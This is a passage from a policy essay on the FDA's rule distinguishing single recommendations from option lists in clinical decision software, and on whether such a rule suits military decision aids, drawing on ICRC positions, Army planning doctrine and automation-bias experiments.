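The developer makes this judgment first, because the policy lets it sell the software without first submitting it to the FDA. Deoras invited companies with questions to write to the agency or use its formal procedures for advice and classification, but the guidance does not require this. In 2022, a developer could avoid regulation by adding unnecessary options, whereas now it can do so by deciding that the other options are unsuitable. Wrongly leaving out an option is probably worse than adding an unnecessary one, since a doctor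 can ignore an extra drug on the screen but may never think of one that is missing.

The FDA could reduce this risk without returning to the 2022 rule. It already recommends that developers explain the basis of a recommendation, and it could ask them to include their reasons for excluding the alternatives. A doctor who read "other drugs excluded because of kidney disease" would at least know to check whether the patient has kidney disease.

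Some experts wanted the FDA to expand its oversight instead. In February 2025, Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, argued that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in health care delivery, with few exemptions. He argued that researchers know too little about how AI affects medical decisions and that it could cause substantial harm, according to Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*. Although he spoke almost a year before the revision, his argument counts against it because software under enforcement discretion can reach patients without the FDA reviewing any data on how well it works.

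Craven had asked Kesselheim about an article by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner. Gottlieb wanted the agency to return to its 2017 to 2019 policies and not require premarket review for tools that add to the information available to clinicians without making autonomous decisions. He suggested the FDA could evaluate how developers design and validate AI tools, then use evidence from practice to verify that the tools improve decisions. His proposal would address some of Kesselheim's concerns, but the 2026 policy does not require such evidence from practice for single-recommendation software.

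The FDA has kept the policy since the town hall, and its website still listed the January text as final in September 2026. In July, it asked for comments on the risks and benefits of non-device software for a report that the Cures Act requires every two years, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, responded on 13 August with a letter supporting the change. It urged the FDA to make the flexibility for single recommendations permanent and stop treating it as enforcement discretion (AHA, 2026). To do that through Criterion 3, the agency would have to accept the coalition's 2023 argument that one recommendation can be a recommendation under the statute.

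## Two views on using the distinction for military decision aids

Published proposals to apply the FDA's device rules to military decision aids are hard to find. The nearest one is about AI in general. When NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, some commenters suggested health regulation such as the FDA's as a possible model, according to its *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024). The cases for and against treating commanders' software as the FDA treated doctors' software therefore have to be assembled from separate arguments about planning, accountability and the law of war, most of which were made in writing about other subjects.

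The rule would treat software that recommends one course of action to a commander more strictly than software that offers several. Like device regulation, it would not have to be a ban, since a military could allow single-recommendation software after extra testing.

### Option lists in military planning

Supporters of such a rule can point out that military staffs already work with lists of options. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) applies the military decision-making process, the US Army's main planning method, to an Army division in large-scale combat. The staff analyzes the mission, develops courses of action, analyzes and compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one and writes the orders. Harrell recommends analyzing the courses of action with a tabletop war game, in which officers play out a plan step by step against what the enemy might do. A properly staffed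 planning cell should be able to complete the whole process in about two days.

Planners also have tests for weeding out bad options. The Marine Corps, which plans in a similar way, uses five, and Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives a short definition of each:

- Feasible: the plan can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available.
- Acceptable: the plan is worth what it will cost.
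- Suitable: the plan accomplishes the task and its purpose.
- Distinguishable: the plans differ from each other.
- Complete: the plan addresses all the tasks.

A plan that passes these tests is then judged by a second set of criteria, which the commander chooses. According to Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, these may include speed, political considerations, protection of the commander's own troops and limits on casualties.

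The fourth test would help with the artificial choice that troubled the FDA's critics. The FDA accepted an allergy tool's list even though every drug on it belonged to a class that the software had already selected. A military staff that applied its own tests could reject a list containing three versions of the same flanking attack, or one padded with plans that the unit lacks the fuel to carry out. A military rule could therefore require options that differ and would work, which is a better standard than a minimum number of options.

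Harrell, an Army major at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, reports that in most Warfighter exercises, which test division staffs, the divisions skip the analysis step that doctrine calls for. The planning cell's rough plan goes straight to publication, and units then fight without the detail they need. A supporter might say that software could do the analysis the staff has no time for. But if the software both writes the options and compares them, the list leaves the staff little to do except agree.

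### Inspection before use and a record afterward

A rule about the form of the output would be fairly easy to check. As with medical software, a reviewer could check it from a demonstration, without seeing secret intelligence or waiting for a war to learn how good the plans are.

The law of war already provides an occasion for such a check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, though the United States has not ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organization with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, argues in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that these reviews must cover decision-support software that forms part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. The ICRC says reviewers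 should consider how users tend to behave, including their automation bias.

Reviewers could easily count the options a decision aid presents, though the ICRC does not suggest this. The ICRC wants a new review whenever someone modifies the software in a way that alters its function or effects. A rule that distinguishes single recommendations from option lists would need that safeguard, because a unit in a hurry might change a setting so that the software shows only the first of three plans.

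A list may also make it easier to hold people to account. If software stores the three plans it displayed and the one the commander picked, an investigator can ask why the commander rejected the other two. With a single recommendation, the investigator can learn from the log only that the commander accepted it. The ICRC recommends post-operation reviews of how users responded to the software, and a record of rejected plans would give reviewers more evidence.

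Accountability may improve the decision itself. Cummings, whose 2004 paper the FDA cites, describes a flight-simulation study in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. People in the study who had to justify their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. But the benefit came from having to explain their decisions, and a military could also demand an explanation from a commander who accepts a single recommendation.

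### The Red Cross and the United Nations on human judgment

The ICRC strongly supports the aim behind a list rule, though not the rule itself. In its view, the law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. Software may inform their judgment but must not replace it.

The ICRC's submission ends with 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support software. In one, the ICRC asks developers to design interfaces that let users challenge an output and understand how the inputs led to it. In another, it tells users to check the output against all other information reasonably available and never to make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. The FDA's Criterion 4 has a similar purpose but concerns what the manufacturer intends rather than what the user does.

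None of the 16 recommendations specifies how many options a system should present. The recommendation on interfaces warns against overwhelming users with information, which a long list could do. The ICRC also accepts some single outputs. It notes that commanders in some countries use computerized estimates of civilian casualties as one source of information when judging whether an attack would be proportionate. Such an estimate resembles the medical risk scores that failed Criterion 3 in 2022.

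Human Rights Watch is more pessimistic. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision-support software can degrade the human judgment that compliance with the law depends on. It attributes this to automation bias, the opacity of machine learning, and the use of statistical inference in place of the qualitative judgments the law requires. A list of options might reduce automation bias, but it would not solve the last problem, because every plan on the list could rest on the same statistics.

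Governments have agreed on much less. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). In a separate resolution, passed 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The United States voted against both. In the UN's summary, neither resolution deals with how software should present its advice.

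The division continued in 2026. During a General Assembly committee debate in October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, while the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. That month 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November extended the existing talks for two years without committing anyone to binding rules. Those talks concern weapons that can attack without further human action, so a treaty resulting from them would probably not cover decision aids.

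Supporters can fairly claim that many governments and humanitarian organizations want humans to keep exercising judgment, but not that any of them regards a list of options as the way to achieve this.

### When a commander needs one answer

Opponents of the rule can also appeal to military doctrine. According to the Army planning text in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, commanders use the full process when they have enough time and staff to examine several courses of action thoroughly. When they do not, they may abbreviate the steps and settle for a satisfactory plan. To save time, the commander can tell the staff to develop a single plan, which soldiers call a directed course of action.

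Once fighting has begun, the Army can also use a faster method, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process, to adjust an existing order. Officers compare the situation with the one planned for in the order and work out whether the difference calls for a change. If it does, they recommend a course of action or ask the commander for guidance, according to The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*. Software that recommended one change to a plan would be doing what the Army expects of its officers, but a rule modeled on the FDA's 2022 position would subject it to more scrutiny than software that listed several options.

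A list of options is even less useful to smaller units. *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment*, an Army paper, describes a company commander who announces an advance toward the enemy with two platoons in front and one behind. The company has rehearsed that scheme, so the announcement gives each platoon leader an initial plan and three rehearsals to run. This saves time because everyone already knows what the one option means.

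These junior leaders may also have had little practice at planning quickly. Army courses rarely train lieutenants and sergeants to plan under significant time limits, according to *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025). An opponent could conclude that they need a clear answer. A supporter could reply that inexperienced leaders are the most likely to accept a bad answer.

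The need for speed also depends on the level of command. Harrell writes that completing the whole planning process every day "is not realistic, especially for multiple courses of action". But his division planners work on the fight after next, and he wants them to give the officers who choose targets enough detail to request support 72 to 96 hours ahead. A staff with three days can compare three plans, so the objection about time is fairly weak for a division headquarters, though it is strong for a company under fire.

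Research on expert decision-making also supports the opponents. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. The researchers expected the commanders to have compared options, but most said they had recognized the situation as a familiar type and thought of one action that suited it. They then imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another action only if they could not make the first one work. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and his group later reported similar behavior among military officers.

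Klein's finding is a good reason not to make every experienced commander compare three plans, but a weaker reason to give them one plan from a computer. In his model, the option comes from the commander's own reading of the situation, and the experience that produced it also helps the commander find its flaws. When software supplies the plan, the commander has to test an option they didn't think of, perhaps before forming a view of the situation. The model would better suit software that checks a plan the commander has already thought of, much as a drug-interaction checker examines a prescription a doctor has already written.

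Supporters have a partial answer in the FDA's 2026 policy, under which the agency does not act against software that recommends a single option if only one is clinically appropriate. A military rule could make a similar exception for situations with only one workable plan, but it would be hard to show that no other plan would work. Doctors can often consult a guideline that rules out the alternatives, while commanders have no such guideline for deciding, for example, whether a division should cross a particular river on a given night.

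If a military adopted the FDA's position on urgent decisions under Criterion 4 along with its distinction between single recommendations and option lists, most software for use in combat would face the stricter treatment no matter how many plans it displayed. The number of options would then matter only for slower planning at higher headquarters.

### Deceived inputs and unknown outcomes

A doctor's software may receive a wrong test result by accident, but an enemy often tries to mislead military software. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* points out that opponents may tamper with a system's data or exploit its weaknesses. Even without deception, training data can quickly go out of date once a war begins, because both sides change their tactics to surprise each other.

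A list offers little protection against this. Suppose an enemy places decoy vehicles beside an undefended bridge, and software that analyzes drone images mistakes them for real ones. Every plan on its list will avoid the bridge. The commander can compare the plans carefully and never learn that the easiest crossing was open. A mistake about the enemy's location is one of the earliest that can occur in planning, and a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook warns that early mistakes become increasingly troublesome as planning continues.

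The ICRC's advice to check the software against other sources is a better defense, and it works equally well whether the software offers one plan or three, because a scout who reports an empty bridge exposes the error in both cases. A list would help further only if the FDA was right in 2022 that people who see a single answer are less likely to look further.

War also makes it hard to find out whether software gives good advice. A medical company can compare its software's recommendations with what happened to thousands of patients. A commander carries out one plan against an enemy who reacts to it, and never sees how the others would have turned out. The outcome of the battle therefore does not prove whether the plan was good or the best available. The ICRC says that reliable or transferable data is extremely difficult to obtain from armed conflicts. It wants developers to record the limits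 of their testing and tell users if a system has been tested only in simulations.

The lack of outcome data is a problem for both sides. Opponents can say that a rule borrowed from medicine assumes evidence that armies rarely have. In Criterion 4, for example, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they validated an algorithm, and a military developer may have little to describe. Supporters can answer that this makes a rule on the form of the output useful, because a reviewer can apply it without knowing how good the advice is. But without outcome data, it would also be hard to tell from real operations whether the rule was helping. Exercises could at least show whether staffs notice more planted errors when they receive a list instead of a single recommendation.

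### A list as cover for the machine's choice

The record of a human choice, which supporters count as an advantage, could also mislead. Cummings argues that software can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Her medical example is APACHE, a system hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings fears that because its predictions have been accurate, overworked staff might follow them by default and feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support. She sees the same danger in weapons software, where commanders might tell themselves that they were only following a recommendation.

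Cummings's argument also applies to lists, though she does not discuss them. A single recommendation at least makes it obvious where the plan came from. If software produces two poor plans and one good one, the commander will take the good one. The log then records that a human chose among three options, although the software in effect determined the choice. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) uses the term "human rubber stamp" for a person who launches an attack based on a system's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Someone who picks the obvious item from a list may be doing much the same thing.

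The software also influences the decision before the commander chooses. In *Deciding under algorithms*, an article on protecting civilian infrastructure, the legal researcher Geairon (2026) argues that decision-support systems affect what commanders can anticipate, compare and justify before an attack. If the software lists three plans and omits one that spares a power station, the commander may be able to justify the chosen plan as the least harmful of the three without knowing that a less harmful one existed.

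Military planning has a safeguard that a doctor working alone lacks, because many people work on a plan. Harrell favors having one group of officers write a plan and another refine it, since the second group asks questions and notices problems that the first has stopped seeing. But Cummings cites research suggesting that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. She thinks a computer may become one more member of the group to which people can shift responsibility. A list that circulates through a large staff could therefore get more scrutiny or less, depending on whether anyone in particular is assigned to question it.

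Some critics doubt that any software feature can solve a problem of human judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* criticizes the belief that technical solutions, such as systems that explain their reasoning, will make up for users' limited understanding of AI. Requiring a list of options is a simpler solution of the same type. Several of the ICRC's proposals focus on users instead, including training them to recognize automation bias and slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. An army could adopt both measures regardless of how many options the software shows.

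### Where the two views part

The disagreement depends largely on four questions:

1. Do people follow a single recommendation more readily than the first item on a list? Supporters assume that they do. If they do not, the rule would burden single-answer software without making anyone safer.
2. Does a list steer people too? Opponents suspect that the ranking, the wording and the missing options can decide the matter while the commander appears to choose freely.
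3. Can users review the basis of the advice in the time they have? Supporters tend to have in mind a headquarters with days to plan, and opponents a commander with minutes. If nobody has time to check the plans, it may matter little whether there are one or three.
4. Who would enforce the rule? The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates. An army that inspected its own decision aids would be judging software that it had ordered, paid for and perhaps already come to depend on.

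## Whether people follow one recommendation more readily than a list

The FDA's 2022 rule assumed that people are more likely to accept an answer when they see only one than when they see several. An experiment that Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published in 2007 comes close to testing this. A single answer helped people most when it was right, but when the computer was wrong, prioritized lists misled them too, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

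People cite other experiments for the same point. Most of these test whether a recommendation is riskier than plain information about the situation. That comparison matters, but it does not show whether one recommendation is riskier than three.

### Four ways to advise on a target

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) summarizes the experiment. Parasuraman worked on both papers, so the summary is partly his account of his own results.

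Participants looked at a simulated battlefield map showing enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A computer aid helped them in one of four ways:

- Information only: a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, which left the decision to the participant.
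- Full prioritized list: every possible pairing, in order of preference.
- Short list: the best three pairings.
- Single output: the best pairing.

The researchers also varied how often the aid's advice was correct, setting it at 80% or 60%.

Correct advice made people's decisions more accurate. Recommendations helped more than information alone, and the single output helped most, followed by the short list and then the full prioritized list. Correct recommendations also made people significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped drastically with all three types of recommendation, but it did not drop significantly with information alone.

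The result for the full prioritized list most undermines the FDA's reasoning. People missed the correct pairing even though the list showed every pairing.

A list may be more useful to doctors, or other experienced professionals who know the case, than to these participants, because it can remind such professionals of facts missing from the record. People in a simulated battle get almost all their information from the screen. The experiment does not rule out this possibility, but it does not support the idea that a list protects people in general.

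The 2022 rule distinguished single recommendations from lists and treated ranked and unranked lists alike, but the experiment's results differed between prioritized lists and an unranked list with supporting facts. When the advice was wrong, people performed similarly with prioritized lists and a single output, and only the unranked list with supporting facts kept them accurate. The FDA had this study available in 2022 but did not cite it.

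### Why a better aid can mislead more

Wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman and his co-authors call this a paradox of decision automation. When mistakes are rare, people have little reason to look for them, so they follow the bad advice. People using the less reliable aid see more mistakes and learn to be careful.

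The more reliable aid may still be the better choice, because it gives wrong advice half as often, 20 times in 100 instead of 40, and that may easily outweigh the extra harm from each error. But a vendor cannot dismiss automation bias by showing that its software is usually right. If software recommends the right drug 99% of the time, a doctor may be less able to catch the remaining 1% of errors than to catch those of an older, less accurate product.

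Parasuraman and colleagues suggest two reasons why information alone did no harm. It leaves users to judge the options themselves, so they do not absorb the computer's valuation, and it keeps the raw data visible. A person who receives recommendations may stop looking for options the computer has not provided.

From this they conclude that automation of high-risk decisions should stay at a moderate level, with room for the operator's own input. Their evidence does not clearly support this advice, because a moderate level would presumably mean something like the short list, which failed along with the others. The results suggest that a designer who wants to protect people from bad advice should either stop ranking the options or make the ranking much more reliable, rather than change the length of a ranked list.

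The FDA's claim was about how often people accept the computer's answer, but the review describes accuracy and speed. A participant who saw a bad short list might have taken its first item, or might have distrusted that item and picked another bad pairing. Both are errors, but only the first is over-reliance on the top suggestion. The review describes a drastic fall in performance for each kind of recommendation and does not identify the single output as the worst.

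### Nine options against three

*The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), a master's thesis at Clemson University, adapted the same task and published the accuracy figures for right and wrong advice. It is useful because it compares a long list with a short one, though it has no single-output condition.

The thesis analyzes data from 82 people: 40 students with an average age of 18 and 42 older adults with an average age of 70. On each trial, they saw three friendly units and three enemy units on a grid and had to find which of the nine friendly-enemy pairs was closest together. At the same time, they watched a second panel and clicked a button when the radio call sign Hunter-6 appeared. Students had 10 seconds per trial and older adults had 20.

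A table on the screen gave the distances. In half of the blocks, it listed all nine pairings by enemy unit, so the user had to search for the shortest distance. In the other half, it listed only the three closest pairings, closest first. Each person completed 160 trials. In every block of 20, the table was correct in 16 trials and contained false distances in 4, and the first false table never came before the tenth trial. Leidheiser told participants that the aid could be very reliable but was not perfect. They could check the table against the grid, which stayed in view.

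| Display | Distances in the table | Students' accuracy | Older adults' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pairings | Correct | 63% | 62% |
| All nine pairings | False | 40% | 39% |
| Closest three pairings | Correct | 80% | 73% |
| Closest three pairings | False | 44% | 44% |

The short list helped a good deal when the table was correct. When the table was false, people did slightly better with three options than with nine, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Participants were also faster with the short list, averaging 7.3 seconds against 8.3.

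Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on how one measures it. Leidheiser infers complacency, or insufficient checking of an automated system, from the gap between a person's accuracy with good advice and with bad advice. Among students, the gap was 23 percentage points with nine pairings and 36 with three. By this measure the short list made people more complacent, as Leidheiser reports in the abstract. But the gap widened because people did better with good advice, and they did no worse with bad advice. Later in the thesis, Leidheiser concedes that the improvement on both kinds of trial is little evidence of complacency.

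A finding that wrong advice does more harm with a single output can also mislead if harm is measured as the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice. If replacing a list with a single output raises accuracy from 60% to 90% when the advice is right and leaves it at 40% when the advice is wrong, the gap grows from 20 points to 50 even though people make no additional mistakes. A fair comparison uses only the cases where the advice is wrong.

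The response times are more troubling because they give no sign that students noticed something odd about the false tables and checked them against the grid. Checking should have made those trials longer, but with the short list, students averaged 4.92 seconds when the distances were false and 4.91 when they were correct. There was no sign of extra checking with the long list either.

Plain information kept people accurate in Rovira's experiment but not in this one, probably because the errors here were in the information itself. A table of false distances misleads even a careful reader who does not check the map. Similarly, if a laboratory records a kidney test under the wrong patient, showing the doctor five drugs instead of one does not correct the error.

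### How far the targeting results travel

Both experiments used a small, artificial task in which the researchers knew the correct answer to every trial. Planning a division's attack is not like that, and neither is choosing between two equally good drugs. The participants in the thesis were students and retired people with no stake in the result. Leidheiser notes that mistakes carried no penalty, and cites earlier research in which people relied less on automation when errors had more serious consequences. An oncologist may therefore check a computer's answer more carefully than a student taking part for course credit.

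People would probably over-rely on the aid more if the task were harder. Leidheiser thinks the task may have been too easy to produce much over-reliance, since people could do it without the aid. The thesis cites a study by Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin that used the same simulation and found more complacency as the load increased, especially among people with less working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. The task involved nine pairs of dots, and work in a busy ward or headquarters would put more load on staff.

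Another weakness of the thesis is that nobody worked without the aid, so it cannot show whether false advice made people do worse than no advice. Students gave wrong answers 56% of the time when the short list was false, but also 20% of the time when it was right, so the thesis cannot show how many of the errors with a false list came from trusting it.

Leidheiser proposes that software should sometimes give less help so that users stay engaged and remember that it can fail. Parasuraman and his co-authors favor adaptive automation, a more developed version of this idea that changes the amount of support to suit the situation or the operator's needs. They acknowledge that critics think it could make systems less predictable. A drug tool built this way might usually name one treatment and occasionally ask the doctor to choose from the guideline's full list. It would be hard to classify under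 a rule that counts options, because the count would change from patient to patient.

### Information against recommendation

Warnings about recommendations are stronger in the older literature, but those studies compare recommendations with plain information rather than with lists of options. In medicine, that would mean comparing software that names a drug with software that displays a patient's potassium level and kidney function.

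Crocoll and Coury ran one such experiment in 1990, which Parasuraman and colleagues summarize. Participants had to identify and engage aircraft in an air-defense task, with help from an imperfect aid. Some received information about a target's status and had to identify the target themselves, while others received a recommendation about what it was. The aid's errors hurt performance more among those who received recommendations. No group received several candidate identities to choose from, so the experiment cannot show whether a list would have helped.

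*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment with 27 professional pilots, in three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no decision aid, another had a status display, which shows the condition of the aircraft, and the third had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. The researchers also varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the type of icing, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

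Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This is good evidence that bad advice can leave a trained person worse off than no advice, which neither targeting study establishes. It also shows that information without a recommendation can do harm. One reason a command may be worse is that the pilot has to work out what condition would justify it and then check whether that condition exists, whereas a pilot who sees where the ice is can reason directly to an action. A doctor who reads the name of a drug has to reason backward in the same way.

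A doctor given a list of five drugs still has to work backward to what the software assumed, although differences among the drugs may provide a clue. An experiment with a third display, showing pilots several possible actions, could have tested whether such differences help, but a modest effect would have been hard to detect with nine pilots per group.

Parasuraman and colleagues use a theory that also groups single outputs with lists. It divides work into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Their example is THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which automates the first three stages to a fairly high degree but leaves a human in control of the fourth. Naming one drug and ranking five both belong to the third stage, at different levels of automation. Crocoll and Coury compared the second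 stage with the third, by giving people either help with understanding a target or a recommendation about it. A regulator can learn little about the levels within the third stage from evidence that moving to it is risky.

### When people and computers write the list together

In medicine and in military planning, a person can usually add an option to the computer's list. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) provides some evidence against counting this as an advantage, though supporters of lists may do so because it keeps the person thinking.

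In one experiment, 30 people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Each level divided four jobs differently between the person and the computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This may be because considering the computer's suggestions while coming up with one's own takes more effort than doing only one of these, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

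Letting the computer choose had milder effects than the FDA's reasoning would suggest. When it selected the option, people had a lower workload, were more aware of the situation and performed slightly better. This is evidence against the view that people stop following a problem as soon as a computer picks the answer. Perhaps they had more attention left to watch what was happening.

Endsley and Kaber measured how well people recovered when the automated system failed, and found that they recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions. A person can usually tell when a machine has stopped working, but a confident recommendation of the wrong drug gives no such signal. The study is therefore better evidence about workload than about automation bias.

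Leidheiser reports that in a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, a higher degree of automation was associated with better performance and less mental effort, but also with worse performance when the automation was unreliable. This trade-off agrees with the pilots' results and with Rovira's.

"Degree of automation", though, rises both when software moves from displaying facts to making a recommendation and when it cuts its recommendations from three to one. A trend across the whole range could come entirely from the first change. Leidheiser's own results do not follow the trend on wrong-advice trials, which is a reason not to assume it holds at every step. Using the meta-analysis to support the FDA's 2022 rule therefore requires evidence that the second change alone makes people worse at catching errors.

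### How well people must choose for a list to win

Even if people follow a single output too readily, a list is better only if they choose well from it. A list can include correct answers that the single output would have missed, but it also lets users reject a correct first answer in favor of a wrong alternative. The worked example below uses invented numbers to compare these effects.

Suppose software names one diagnosis and is right 80% of the time. Doctors accept the diagnosis 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. If they reject a right diagnosis, they think again and come back to it 70% of the time. If they reject a wrong one, they find the right one 60% of the time. Let:

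- *p* be the chance that the software is right (0.80)
- *a* be the chance that doctors accept a right answer (0.95)
- *b* be the chance that they accept a wrong answer (0.70)
- *h* be their accuracy after rejecting a right answer (0.70)
- *k* be their accuracy after rejecting a wrong answer (0.60)

The joint accuracy of the doctor and the software is then:

Single-output accuracy = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*k*

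= 0.80 × [0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70] + 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60

= 0.788 + 0.036 = 0.824, or 82.4%

The doctors are a little better than the software alone. Of the 17.6 errors in every 100 cases, 14 are commission errors, in which the doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. Over-reliance causes most of the mistakes in this example, so the FDA's concern about automation bias is fair here.

Now suppose the software lists three diagnoses and the right one is among them 93% of the time. When it is not, doctors look beyond the list 20% of the time and then find the right diagnosis 60% of the time. Let *c* be the chance that the list contains the right answer, *s* the chance that doctors end up with it when it is there, *d* the chance that they look beyond a list that lacks it, and *m* their accuracy when they do. Then:

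List accuracy = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*dm*

= 0.93*s* + 0.07 × 0.20 × 0.60

= 0.93*s* + 0.0084

The list wins if this exceeds 0.824, which requires:

*s* > (0.824 − 0.0084) / 0.93 ≈ 0.877

Doctors must therefore pick the right diagnosis more than about 87.7% of the time when it is on the list. Students in Leidheiser's experiment fell short of that rate, choosing correctly 80% of the time from a list of three that included the right answer, though they had only ten seconds and a second task to watch.

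If the first item is the diagnosis the software would have given alone, the right answer is first in 80 of the 93 cases in which the list contains it, and second or third in the other 13. If doctors always took the first item from these lists, they would be right in 80 cases. Looking beyond the lists that lack the answer would add fewer than one more, for a total of 80.8%, slightly worse than the single output.

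To do better, doctors have to get some of the 13 right without getting many of the 80 wrong. If they pick the right answer 95% of the time when it is first, they must also pick it at least 43% of the time when it is second or third. If the alternatives distract them and the first figure drops to 90%, the second must rise to about 74%. Each percentage point lost when the right answer is first has to be offset by about six points when it is second or third, because the right answer is first about six times as often.

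The threshold depends only weakly on automation bias. If doctors accepted wrong single diagnoses 95% of the time instead of 70%, the list would still have to beat 79.4%, and doctors would need to choose correctly from it 84.5% of the time. This increase in over-reliance lowers the threshold by only about three points, because the software is seldom wrong and doctors who reject a wrong answer often fail to find the right one.

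Changes in the software's accuracy matter more. With the same doctors, software that was right 60% of the time would give a joint accuracy of 66.3%. If its list of three still contained the right answer 93% of the time, doctors would need to choose correctly only 70.4% of the time. Lists are most promising for problems where software has difficulty identifying the right answer but can narrow down the options.

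Figures from the targeting task show how average accuracy can hide a safety problem. With a table that is correct 80% of the time, the students' overall accuracy with nine pairings was about 58%. If they had got every false trial wrong with the short list, they would still have scored 64%, because they did so much better with it on the other trials. The short list would have looked like an improvement on average, even though the students never answered correctly when it was wrong.

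The formula counts every error equally. That may be acceptable for software that chooses between two similar antibiotics, but it is misleading if the software's errors are more harmful than the ones people would make unaided, for example if it sometimes recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic. A fuller comparison would weight each kind of error by its harm. A list could then be worth using even if average accuracy were lower, provided it prevented the worst mistakes.

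### Prediction sets and wrong advice from AI

Current AI systems can produce a list of answers, called a prediction set, whose length varies with their uncertainty. The developer uses past cases to calibrate the set so that it includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 93%. The set may contain one diagnosis for a clear case and six for a difficult one.

This design could avoid much of the harm in the worked example. A fixed list of three offers two distractions even when the first answer is almost certainly right. A prediction set would show alternatives mainly when the software is likely to be wrong, so doctors could find the right answer in more of the 13 hard cases without risking mistakes on the 80 easy ones. It also fits the FDA's 2026 policy better than a fixed list, since the software would show a single option only when it rated no other as plausible.

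The calibrated rate is an average, however, so a set that includes the right diagnosis 93% of the time overall may do so much less often for a rare disease. The rate can also fall if the hospital's patients differ from those in the calibration data. If doctors learn that a one-item set signals high confidence, they may treat it as a guarantee and check it less than they would an ordinary single output.

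Lists have to be longer to contain the right answer more often. In the worked example, if lists contained the right answer 99% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the required success rate would fall from 87.7% to about 83.1%. But doctors would have to reach that rate with more wrong answers on each list. Whether longer lists are worthwhile depends on how well people choose from lists of different lengths.

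To learn whether a prediction set is better than a single answer, a researcher has to compare it with the top answer from the same AI. Showing that people do better with the set than with no help is not enough, because they might do even better with the single answer.

Trials that deliberately give physicians wrong AI advice need to be interpreted with similar care. If physicians given wrong advice make more mistakes than physicians given none, the trial has shown that AI can mislead them, as the icing displays misled the pilots, but not that the number of suggestions made any difference. To test that, the researchers would need four conditions, with right or wrong advice given as either one answer or several.

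Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Physicians might, for example, follow a wrong single diagnosis 70% of the time and a wrong first item on a list 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 decisions with wrong advice in each group, and more if each physician contributes several. If the software is wrong in one case out of five, each group would need about 1,750 cases. Sarter and Schroeder had 180 approaches per group, and the aid was inaccurate in only some of them.

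The researchers could save time by making the software wrong more often, but Rovira's results suggest that this would change the behavior they wanted to measure. People who see an aid fail in two cases out of five become warier of it, so the trial could make both the single output and the list look safer than they would be in a hospital.

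## How a machine-made list can also steer the choice

Software can rank five drugs for atrial fibrillation from most to least recommended and still pass Criterion 3. The FDA's guidance accepts that exempt software may "influence" a health care decision. In 2022, however, the agency also treated a list as a way to reduce over-reliance, which assumes that people who see several options judge them for themselves.

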